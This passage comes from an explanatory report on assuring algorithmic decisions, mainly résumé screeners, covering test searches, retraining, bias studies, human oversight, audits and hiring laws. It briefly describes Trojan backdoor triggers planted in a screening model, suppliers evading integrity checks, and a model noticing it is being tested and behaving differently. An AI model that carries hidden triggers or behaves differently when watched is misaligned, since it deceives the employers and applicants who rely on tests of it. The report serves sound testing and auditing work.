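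She should read the undecided cases as well as the failures, because an undecided verdict means that the tester has not yet determined whether the case passes or fails.

Referred cases also provide new tests with little extra work. The program can score them without affecting the outcome, and the developers can compare its scores with the recruiter's. But all these cases come from outside the assured region, so the developers could not use them to detect whether the program had started to fail inside it, perhaps because applicants had changed. The recruiter would also need to read a small random sample from inside the region. This arrangement assumes that people review the referred cases carefully, which needs to be tested.

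### Retraining on the failures

Retraining is the more ambitious response, and it is the last of the four aims of the Deakin Applied Artificial Intelligence Initiative. In the lifecycle Ashmore and colleagues describe, a model that fails a test or a proof goes back for more data or training.

One NIPS reviewer asked whether developers may train on the cases that the search finds, and worried that this might lead to endless rounds of testing. The reviewer suggested that developers might retrain the model and assume that its error is no larger than before.

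Developers may use the cases for training, and the cases are informative because they come from places where the program is wrong. But a case used for training is no longer good evidence about the program. In the worked example, suppose the developers add x = 2 to the training data and the program memorizes that one answer. Its deviation at x = 2 falls from 0.6 to 0, but at x = 1.9 it is still about 0.6. If the tester repeats her old tests, she gets 0.2, 0.3 and 0. The Gaussian process then predicts a deviation of 0.03 at x = 1.9, with an upper limit of 0.13. The scenario would pass easily even though nothing there has improved, because training on the tested points has violated the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption.

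The reviewer's suggestion of assuming that the error has not grown is unsafe because retraining can create new mistakes elsewhere, like the update that made a doctor's software fail on elderly patients. If the largest squared deviation was 9, for an applicant with a career break, the developers might reduce it to 1 but raise the squared deviation for a nurse who trained abroad from 4 to 16. A repaired program therefore needs a new verdict, and its old assured region is no longer valid.

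The new test need not take as much work as the old one. Retraining changes A(x), the program's decision, but not a(x), the recruiter's. If she has read 200 applications, the developers could retrain the program on 100 and check it on the other 100. Running the repaired program on those takes almost no work. Ashmore and colleagues likewise want the verification data to be independent of the training data, although testers may add deliberately chosen cases.

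The 100 reserved readings can't be reused indefinitely. If the developers try ten repairs and keep whichever does best on them, they have in effect started to fit the program to those readings as well. The readings also cover only scenarios that the search chose for the old program, and the repaired one may fail in others. Finding those failures requires a fresh search, with some new readings.

Adding a few cases may not change the program much. Thirty failures added to 20,000 old applications would make up 0.15 per cent of the training data, so developers would have to give them extra weight or collect more like them. At some point it is cheaper to stop retraining and refer the remaining failures to a person.

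### Repairs from the Research Council project

In its 2025 announcement of the project's results, the Deakin Applied Artificial Intelligence Initiative reports new techniques that adjust biased predictions, "boosting fairness without sacrificing accuracy", but gives no figures for fairness or accuracy.

Such an adjustment can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how the program's original decisions compare with the gold standard, which here is a careful recruiter's choices. Suppose a program shortlists 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and the correction equalises the numbers by replacing the 10 lowest-ranked men on the shortlist with the 10 highest-ranked rejected women. If the recruiter would have made the same changes, the program's agreement with her rises from 90 to 100 per cent. If she would have chosen the original list, agreement falls from 100 to 90 per cent, though the correction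 may still be right if her choices are biased.

This kind of adjustment works on a black box, since it needs only the program's outputs and, in this example, each applicant's sex. It leaves the program unchanged, but the user now relies on the program and the adjustment together, so a tester should treat the two as a new algorithm.

The announcement also mentions that the group used knowledge distillation, in which developers train a new model largely on the outputs of an old one, to make improved versions of models. The new model needs its own test, like any other retrained model.

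Another output, a defence against "Trojan" triggers, addresses failures that the Deakin search is badly suited to find. An attacker might train a screening program to give top marks to any application containing a particular odd phrase but behave normally otherwise. The deviation would be enormous for applications with the phrase and unremarkable for almost identical ones without it. Because the search assumes that deviation changes smoothly between similar applications, it would be unlikely to test the ones containing the phrase.

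### Checking that the deployed program is the tested one

A verdict applies only to the version the tester examined. If she has the program's file, she can check that it is still that version by comparing its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file does, with the hash of the file she tested. She can't do this if the program runs on a supplier's computers and she can only send it inputs.

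She can still compare its answers with those of the tested version, but most inputs reveal little. If a program shortlists everyone who scores at least 5, and tampering lowers all its scores by 0.03, an applicant who had scored 9 is still shortlisted, but one who had scored 5.02 is not. Testing a few inputs close to the point where the answer changes can therefore reveal an alteration that testing hundreds of ordinary inputs would not.

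*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) applies this idea to neural networks. It transforms ordinary inputs into "sensitive samples", for which the network's output changes readily when its internal numbers change. In experiments, the method detected more than 99 per cent of attacks with fewer than ten queries. A later version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, reports more than 99.95 per cent.

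The Deakin group uses Bayesian optimisation to find such inputs. In *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization* (2019), Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues first train a network that compresses the data into a few numbers, because even an image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, far too many for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. They then search the compressed versions for the most sensitive sample. Their published code compares the method's detection rate with those of *VerIDeep* and of randomly chosen training images. The group extended the work in a journal article, *Verification of integrity of deployed deep learning models using Bayesian Optimization* (2022).

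These checks detect a change but do not show whether it is harmful. A supplier's routine update may trigger the same alarm as an attack, which is reasonable because both make the old verdict out of date. A dishonest supplier could also try to recognise the test inputs and use the original program only for those. The checker may be dishonest too. *PublicCheck* (2022) points out that a verification service could supply the hash of an already compromised version, and proposes checks that do not depend on trusting one private verifier.

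Cryptography can give a stronger guarantee. *VeriDL* (2021) verifies the output of every unit in a network, so it offers certainty instead of a high detection rate, but generating the proof takes a long time. The paper suggests looking for a faster method that would give, for example, 95 per cent certainty.

Kroll's approach is meant for public bodies that want to keep part of a decision rule secret. It has two steps:

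1. Before making any decisions, the body publishes a commitment to its rule. This works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the rule from it, and the body cannot later substitute another rule without detection.
2. With each decision, the body supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule really produced that decision but reveals nothing else about the rule.

A tax office could use this to show that it followed its stated policy when choosing whom to audit, without telling tax cheats how to avoid selection. Kroll argues that publishing the source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of accountability. Reading the code of a lottery, for instance, does not show that the draw was honest.

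If the tester examines the same version that the body commits to, the proofs show that her verdict applies to each decision, but they cannot improve the verdict. Robodebt could have supplied a valid proof with every debt notice, because it applied its unlawful rule exactly as written.

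## Can the method be applied to decisions about people?

Decisions about people motivate the Deakin research, but its first two experiments used a simulator and labelled digits, so nobody had to give a judgement while they ran. Gopakumar and colleagues describe a search in which a human expert judges each new case, but they did not run one.

For the search to work with a recruiter, a parole board or a doctor, several things must hold:

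- A few numbers can describe each case, so that the search can move from one case to another.
- Both the person and the program treat similar cases similarly.
- The person gives much the same answer when she sees the same case again.
- The invented cases could really occur.
- The program behaves the same way in the test as it does in use.

Résumé screening probably comes closest to meeting these conditions, because recruiters already judge applicants from a document and a tester can write as many résumés as she needs.

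### Building the test applications

The tester starts with a real job advert and writes a base application that meets every requirement. She chooses the features to vary. For a software job, these might be months of experience, length of the longest career break, number of required skills, number of preferred skills, years since the applicant last used the main skill, and number of past employers. A scenario x is then a list of six numbers. The search generates the numbers, and a template turns them into an application.

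In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) built profiles in this way for Malt, the freelance marketplace where they work. They combined features such as skills, experience, daily rate and customer ratings into 10,800 invented freelancers, and paired each one with 16 project descriptions. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash then rated the chance of hiring for each of the 172,800 pairs three times on a ten-point scale.

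A simple weighted sum of the features accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the model's scores. This gives some support to the smoothness assumption, because a weighted sum changes gradually as its inputs change. But every freelancer had one, five or nine years of experience, so the design could not distinguish a gradual rise from a sudden jump at three years.

The choice of features also limits which failures the search can find. If every invented nurse trained in the same country, the search cannot reveal that the program marks down nurses who trained abroad.

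### Why thresholds cause trouble

Many jobs have an eligibility threshold, and the deviation can change abruptly there. Suppose a job requires five years' experience and all the test applicants have done some part-time work. The recruiter counts that work in full and accepts applicants with 60 months or more. The program discounts it and accepts them only if they have 66 months or more. The two disagree only about applicants with 60 to 65 months, all of whom the recruiter accepts and the program rejects.

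A tester who tries 48 months and 72 months finds no deviation at either. If the kernel has a length scale of 24 months, the Gaussian process then predicts no deviation at 60 months, and its standard deviation there falls to about 17 per cent of its value before the tests. The search is therefore unlikely to test 60 months, the only point where there is a deviation.

If the tester knows about a threshold, she can test applications on both sides of it and model each side separately. This approach does not help with thresholds the program has learned and nobody has written down.

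She can also compare scores instead of verdicts, because a score may change when the verdict does not. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four language models on 210 invented résumés for 14 jobs in India. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72 out of 100. The average fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they instead added three preferred ones. Yet the model shortlisted all three versions every time, so a search that used only its verdicts would have had no change to guide it.

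Scores are also hard to compare, because the same number can mean different things. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off that best reproduced each model's shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73. A score of 60 therefore tends to mean "shortlist" from one model and "reject" from another, and a recruiter's 60 may mean something else. It is safer to ask both the recruiter and the program for something with a shared meaning, such as the chance out of ten that the applicant deserves an interview.

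### What the recruiter does

A recruiter who knows that the applicants are invented has little reason to read their résumés carefully. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) addressed this problem in *Incentivized Resume Rating*. Employers rate résumés they know to be hypothetical, and the researchers use the ratings to match them with real job seekers. According to Wharton's website for researchers, careless or untruthful ratings would bring an employer worse matches. Each employer rated 40 résumés, with a break after every ten.

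Kessler and colleagues asked employers separately how much they wanted a candidate and how likely they thought the candidate was to accept an offer. This distinction also matters for assurance, because a recruiter may pass over an excellent applicant she expects to turn the job down. If her decision is compared with the output of a program that rates only ability, she would seem to have rated his ability lower than the program did. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that their question about the probability of hiring may have mixed interest in the candidate with the likelihood of acceptance.

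The recruiter should also answer before she sees the program's decision. In *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026), a language model's labels matched 924 of the 927 values that recruiters had recorded. But the recruiters had seen the deployed system's prediction first and could confirm it. The 99.7 per cent agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would have given the same answers on their own.

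### Measuring her inconsistency

Unlike Thermocalc, a recruiter may not give the same answer each time. HRreview's *Research finds that recruiters are not consistent when reviewing resumes* describes a study by Kickresume, a company that sells résumé-writing software. Kickresume had six recruiters assess 12,000 pairs of adverts and résumés, and repeated some pairs without telling them. It reports that the recruiters could consistently identify unsuitable candidates, but were consistent only 40 per cent of the time about candidates they had judged suitable. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the study is a vendor's own and used few recruiters.

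A tester can measure the same thing by slipping repeats into the test. If r₁ and r₂ are the recruiter's two scores for one application, the variance of her scores is roughly

v = average of (r₁ − r₂)² / 2

Suppose she rereads 20 applications, gives ten the same score as before and changes the other ten scores by two points. The average squared difference is 2, so v is 1, and her scores typically differ from her own average by about one point.

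That is enough to produce false failures. Suppose a program always gives exactly the recruiter's average score, and the tolerance is two points, or 4 when squared. If her errors follow a normal distribution, about 4.6 per cent of her scores will be more than two points from the program's. In a test of 180 applications, the program would appear to fail about eight times, even though all its scores were correct.

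The tester can solve this by averaging three fresh readings of each apparent failure. She should leave out the original reading, because she picked that application for its extreme result. With three fresh readings, the chance that a correct score still looks like a failure is below one in a thousand.

An inconsistent recruiter also makes the search less likely to avoid isolated peaks. Gopakumar and colleagues say that the search tends to avoid them only if the measurement noise is small.

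### How many judgements a search would cost

The alloy search took about 200 tests for seven inputs, or nearly 30 for each. At that rate, six features would take about 180 applications. Adding the 20 repeats and 24 fresh readings of apparent failures brings the total to 224, which is between five and six of Kessler and colleagues' sessions of 40 résumés. At three minutes per reading, the recruiter would spend about eleven hours.

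An employer with thousands of applications for similar jobs could manage that. The figure may well be too low, though, because the rate of 30 tests per input comes from a noise-free simulator. It also covers only one recruiter, one kind of job and one version of the program, and it is enough only to find a large disagreement, not to show that none exists.

### Applications that could exist, and prisoners who could not

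A tester who varies each feature independently will create some impossible people, such as a 24-year-old with fifteen years' experience. Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately accepted unrepresentative profiles because independent variation shows how much weight a model gives to each feature. Such profiles are a bigger problem in a search for the largest deviation, which may return a combination that no applicant has. Simple rules can exclude the impossible cases, and a person should review the largest remaining deviations before they count as failures.

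Even carefully constructed résumés contain some mistakes. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used language models to write pairs of résumés, checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to confirm that the résumés in their study suited the jobs as intended, and agreement averaged 81 per cent.

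The method is much harder to apply to an invented parole file than to an invented alloy. Thermocalc can calculate the phases of an alloy that nobody has made, because the same physical laws apply to it. A parole board decides partly by questioning the prisoner, and an invented prisoner can't answer. Its members could judge a written summary instead, but that is a different task from a hearing, and their answers may depend on how they fill in what the summary omits. If half of them would release the prisoner and half would not, later events can't show which half was right, because the prisoner doesn't exist. In that case there may be no right answer to compare the algorithm's decision with.

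A tester who changes one fact in a real file still has to invent others. If she lowers a man's age at first arrest from 25 to 15, she has to decide what he did in the ten years between, and different histories would justify different decisions. For parole, it is probably better to choose among real cases that a board has already heard, even though the test can then find only failures that occur in those cases.

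Hospital discharge lies between the two. Doctors can give sensible answers about a written case, but in practice they also see how the patient looks and moves.

### Comparing language models with recruiters

Studies that compare language models with recruiters have had mixed results. Vaishampayan and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4's ratings of 736 real applicants with those of human recruiters. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated.

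*AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) is more favourable. Its human evaluators gave an average score of 7.68 and its model 7.76, which the paper treats as a sign of high agreement. But the averages can match even when the scores for every applicant differ. If a recruiter gives two applicants 9 and 5 and the model gives them 5 and 9, both average 7. The paper also reports correlations, which are better evidence, though the correlation can be good even when the model's score for one applicant is very wrong.

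*Evaluating AI Recruitment Sourcing Tools by Human Preference* (2025) compared eight recruiters with a language model acting as a judge. Recruiters who agreed more often with the majority of their colleagues also agreed more often with the model. The paper goes too far in treating this as strong support for using the model in place of recruiters, because the same pattern would appear if the model agreed with the most typical recruiter 60 per cent of the time and with everyone else less often.

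If a model could stand in for the recruiter, a search would cost almost nothing, but its results would depend heavily on the choice of model. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models used in place of recruiters gave differing judgements on 39 per cent of résumés.

These studies measure how closely the program and the recruiter typically agree on the applications the researchers happened to have. None was designed to find the application on which the two differ most.

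### Pairs with a known answer

Castleman and colleagues test screeners on pairs of résumés constructed so that the right answer is known. They do not use recruiters' choices as the standard because recruiters can be wrong or biased too. They generate a résumé that meets the requirements of a real job advert, then make a weaker version by removing one to three required qualifications or a stronger one by adding one to three preferred ones. A screener should rank the better résumé higher. If two résumés differ only in irrelevant details such as the applicant's name, it should rank neither above the other.

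The researchers tested nine models on job adverts from 25 categories. For four of the models, the table gives the share of pairs in which the model chose the better résumé. Each range covers two sets of résumés, written by different language models.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
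| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The low figures look worse than they are, because most models' errors were refusals to choose. GPT-5 picked the weaker résumé in only about a tenth of its errors, while the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in about two thirds. An employer can take the time to have a person review undecided pairs, but has no warning when a model confidently picks the weaker applicant.

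Performance fell by an average of 9 percentage points when Castleman and colleagues used real, anonymised résumés from an online forum. Tests that use tidy, invented applications therefore probably overstate how well screeners perform. Newer models have since replaced all nine models tested, so the individual scores are now less useful than the method.

### Changing only the name

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models on pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" on whether to interview each applicant in 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, human employers favoured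 white names by 1.6 points in a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies.

Most of the later models also favoured women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a similar result by Rozado, who tested 22 models across 70 professions and found that nearly all favoured female candidates.

These gaps are averages, so they understate how often a name changes a decision. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15 per cent. Most of these differences cancelled out because some favoured the Black applicant and others the white one, which left the gap of 3 points. Even Gemma-4-31B, which had the fewest such pairs among the later models, had 547. Some of the differences may be random. Gao and colleagues used a setting meant to make answers repeatable, but Roy and colleagues ran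 each evaluation 20 times with the same setting to allow for variation.

Roy and colleagues also compared Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no significant difference in scores overall. Yet a DeepSeek model gave "Rahul Damor" 30 out of 100 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70 for the same surgeon's post, although the two candidates were supposed to differ only in surname. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. These examples show that two scores can differ by 40 points even when the average difference is near zero, but the researchers picked them out afterwards, so they do not show how common such gaps are.

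The Deakin search would be fairly easy to apply here. The tester could let f(x) be the difference between a program's scores for the same application under two names, averaged over several runs, and no recruiter would have to read anything. But if each test needs only a little computing time, the tester can run hundreds of thousands of them, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, and a search designed to need fewer tests is less useful. The search helps most when a person has to supply the answers, but its assumptions are also hardest to meet in that case.

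### Automated search for bad behaviour

Castleman and colleagues write test cases automatically but do not use earlier results to decide what to try next. They borrow from two software testing methods. Metamorphic testing changes a program's input and checks whether the output changes as a given rule requires. Mutation testing makes small, deliberate changes to the program to see whether a test detects them.

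Developers of language models also run adaptive searches, in which one model writes scenarios, the model under test responds, and another model grades the response. The graders usually look for a fault described beforehand, such as deceiving a user. Like the Deakin search, these searches use earlier results to choose new tests, but they measure a preset fault rather than the distance from a human decision. They could find a screener that deceives a recruiter about an applicant's qualifications, but they would miss one that ranks honest applicants in an order the recruiter would reject, unless someone had defined that as a fault.

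### When the program behaves differently in use

The notation A(x) implies that the program's decision depends only on the application, which is not true of a screener that compares applicants with one another. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it appeared second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it appeared first. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be chosen when it appeared last.

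A test that scores applications one at a time would miss this. If the employer's system ranks applicants in lists, the scenario has to include the other applicants and their order, which adds many more dimensions to the search. It is simpler to have the program score each application separately in both the test and real use. Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest that such scores can be stable, since only about 2.5 per cent of their pairs received different scores across three runs, and those scores never differed by more than one point.

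A language model may also recognise an invented application as a test and respond to it differently.

### Would a human reviewer be enough?

Employers and public bodies often reply that this testing is unnecessary because a person reviews the program's recommendations. A reviewer does have advantages, since she sees actual cases instead of invented ones and may have information that the program lacks.

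Green (2022) reviewed the evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people generally can't oversee government algorithms reliably. One problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, which persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

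People also overrule algorithms in the wrong cases. In several American jurisdictions, judges often rejected recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in detention. They were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm's reasoning does not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

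Green does cite a case in which oversight worked. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that screens reports of neglect and abuse. He also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. On this evidence, reviewers can be useful, but nobody should assume they will catch the mistakes.

More recent evidence from hiring supports the same conclusion. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from a simulated AI that preferred applicants of certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed the advice up to 90 per cent of the time. Recruiters who answer for their choices might be more careful than participants in an experiment, but they may have less time.

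How often a reviewer disagrees with the program is a poor measure of her usefulness. Suppose a program makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, and a reviewer overturns 1,000 decisions at random. She will correct about 30 mistakes and create about 970, raising the total to about 1,240. Review improves accuracy only if more than half of the decisions she overturns were wrong.

Reviewers may also have aims of their own. Tschiatschek and colleagues add that reviewers who handle different regions or groups may need to coordinate, because decisions that seem sensible individually can together work against a goal for the whole population.

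The employer can use the results of a Deakin search to show the reviewer where the program tends to fail, and to test her. For the test, the employer could mix 40 invented applications into her normal work, 20 that the program wrongly rejects, as confirmed by repeated readings, and 20 that it judges correctly. If she overturns 15 of the wrong decisions and only one of the right ones, her review is a real safeguard. If she accepts nearly all 40 decisions, the employer should treat the process as automated.

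## What audits, standards and laws require

An employer that has tested both its screener and its reviewers knows roughly where each goes wrong, but applicants, courts and regulators have only the employer's word. An assurance scheme should give these outsiders a reason to believe a claim they cannot check themselves. The strength of that reason depends on who makes the claim, which criteria apply, who checks it and what evidence the checker sees.

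### How an assurance audit works

Lam and colleagues call their version of this process a criterion audit. The company claims that its system satisfies a law or standard. Published criteria set out what that involves, and each must be precise enough for an auditor to decide from evidence whether the company meets it. The auditor either has no contract with the company or works under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. The audit has five steps:

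1. The auditor learns how the system works and what the company uses it for, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
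5. The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed.

An auditor could instead test the algorithm directly. Lam and colleagues prefer reviewing the company's own tests, partly because a large company may have hundreds of algorithms and partly because auditors may not judge their own tests impartially. They accept that direct testing is a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. Direct testing also helps because an auditor who reviews documents will mostly see the failures that the company looked for. If the company measured only average accuracy, nobody has searched for the largest deviation.

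A good auditor also looks beyond the algorithm. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring system lists candidates over several pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. An auditor checking the bias figures therefore needs to know who appears on that page, which a table of average scores would not show.

### An assurance case for a résumé screener

An assurance case is a structured argument that uses evidence to support a claim. Engineers have long written assurance cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones until a reader can inspect the evidence for each.

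Suppose an employer claims that whenever its screener decides an application alone, its score is within two points of a careful recruiter's. A short case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter's scores are a sound standard. | A second recruiter scored 200 test applications without seeing the names or the first recruiter's scores, and nearly always came within two points. | Both recruiters may share a prejudice. |
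| The screener stays within two points in the region where it decides alone. | The map of the assured region, and 300 fresh applications from that region with no larger gap. | The screener may have an abrupt threshold between the tested cases. |
| A recruiter reads every other application. | The system's log for the past three months. | The form may not record the feature that separates the regions. |
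| The screener in use is the version that the tester examined. | Matching hashes of the two files. | The supplier may update the program without notice. |

The second row does not fully support the main claim, because 300 clean results still allow a failure rate of about 1 per cent, or about 85 in 8,500 applications. The employer can weaken the claim to "at least 99 per cent of decisions", or keep the stronger claim and admit that it assumes smoothness. Writing out the argument makes this gap easy to see, whereas readers might miss it in a test report with the same figures.

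An assurance case can also be a mere formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Someone writing a case for a screener has a similar temptation to assume the conclusion. They also choose the claim, so an employer can write a sound case for a claim too weak to help anyone. In a criterion audit the claim comes from a law or standard, which avoids this problem only if that law or standard is strict enough.

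### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023, so it is the best evidence of how such a duty works. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that employers that use an automated employment decision tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer whose recruiters give a score the same weight as an interview can therefore conclude that the law does not apply.

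The audit centres on the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose a program shortlists 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. The rates are 30 and 20 per cent, so the ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied with it, but may still face a claim under discrimination law.

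An auditor can learn very little about individual decisions from a good impact ratio. If the employer replaced the program with a lottery that picked 60 of the 200 men and 60 of the 200 women, the ratio would be 1. If the recruiter would also have chosen 60 of each, the lottery's results would differ from her choices for an average of 168 of the 400 applicants.

The ratio can even miss discrimination between the groups it compares. For tools that give scores, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, it still interviews no women.

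### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, while an industry report suggests that over 98 per cent of them use applicant-tracking software. Employers that published nothing may still have been complying, because many such systems may fall outside the law and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An earlier group of researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance".

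In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier group, which examined 13 reports, found that 96 per cent of the individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each of those 13 reports contained about 30 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4 per cent chance of being low, about 70 per cent of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

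The data behind audits are often poor. An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' data and includes little or none of its own. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue tools that seem to include results from the same analyses, which pooling might explain. Auditors may use test data when there is too little real data, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so the audit provided no information about the program.

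Most audits, 83 per cent, also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

The lower limit holds if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit if they all belong to it and were selected. Suppose the program selected 40 of 100 women and half of the men, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. With 50 more applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be from 27 to 60 per cent. If the men's rate stays at 50 per cent, the ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2.

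On these assumptions, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent, which is a fairer estimate of the uncertainty but still large enough to make many of the reassuring results doubtful.

### Enforcement in New York

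The city did little to enforce the law in its first two years. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection between July 2023 and June 2025, and called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published.

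The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 for one violation that lasts a year. A fine of that size could deter most employers if they expected the city to detect the violation.

The city may now be more likely to notice violations. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, has set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October 2026 the department also proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer-protection laws by blaming their technology. Better enforcement would produce more audits and more complete ones, but they would still measure the same ratio.

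### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires much more than a ratio. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of the systems that motivate the Deakin research.

| Use | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Screening résumés | Yes. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates. |
| Predicting reoffending for parole | Generally yes, if the authority that uses it is responsible for carrying out criminal penalties. The Act bans predictions of crime that rely solely on profiling or personality traits. |
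| Hospital decisions | Emergency triage is. Software for diagnosis or treatment is if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A tool that only forecasts free beds probably isn't. |
| Ending payment for care | Yes, if a public authority uses it to decide who is eligible for healthcare. For private health insurers, Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing, and does not clearly cover refusing a claim. |

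None of these duties applies yet. An amending law postponed them, according to a National Law Review report of July 2026. The duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that companies need were late.

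Article 9 comes closest to the Deakin test. It requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. Setting a threshold beforehand is much like setting a tolerance τ, and it prevents the provider from choosing a threshold to fit the results.

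But the provider chooses the metric. One provider might require 95 per cent accuracy, and another might require that fewer than 1 per cent of scores differ from a recruiter's by more than two points. Both are probabilistic thresholds, and a program could meet either while failing badly on a few applicants. Searching for the largest deviation would be a sensible way to find foreseeable risks, but Article 9 does not require it.

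The Act also defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies. A screener therefore has to work as its provider describes, and a recruiter who expects something else has to read the instructions to discover the difference. Under Articles 13 and 15, those instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, along with foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups. A provider that had mapped an assured region could include the map in the instructions.

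Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and reject or reverse its output. This requirement is demanding, given the evidence that people often fail at such oversight. However, the Act does not require testing the overseers, for example by planting known mistakes in the outputs they review.

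For every use in Annex III except biometrics, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A hiring tool can therefore carry the CE mark, the European sign that a product meets legal requirements, without any outsider having tested it. Authorities can investigate later and impose fines, which gives providers a reason to be honest, but a recruiter who sees the mark is still relying on the provider's own declaration.

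### Australia and the United Kingdom

From 10 December 2026, an amendment to Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The requirement applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one, and the decision could significantly affect a person's rights or interests. The policy must list the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. A program that filters job applicants before a recruiter sees them would probably be covered.

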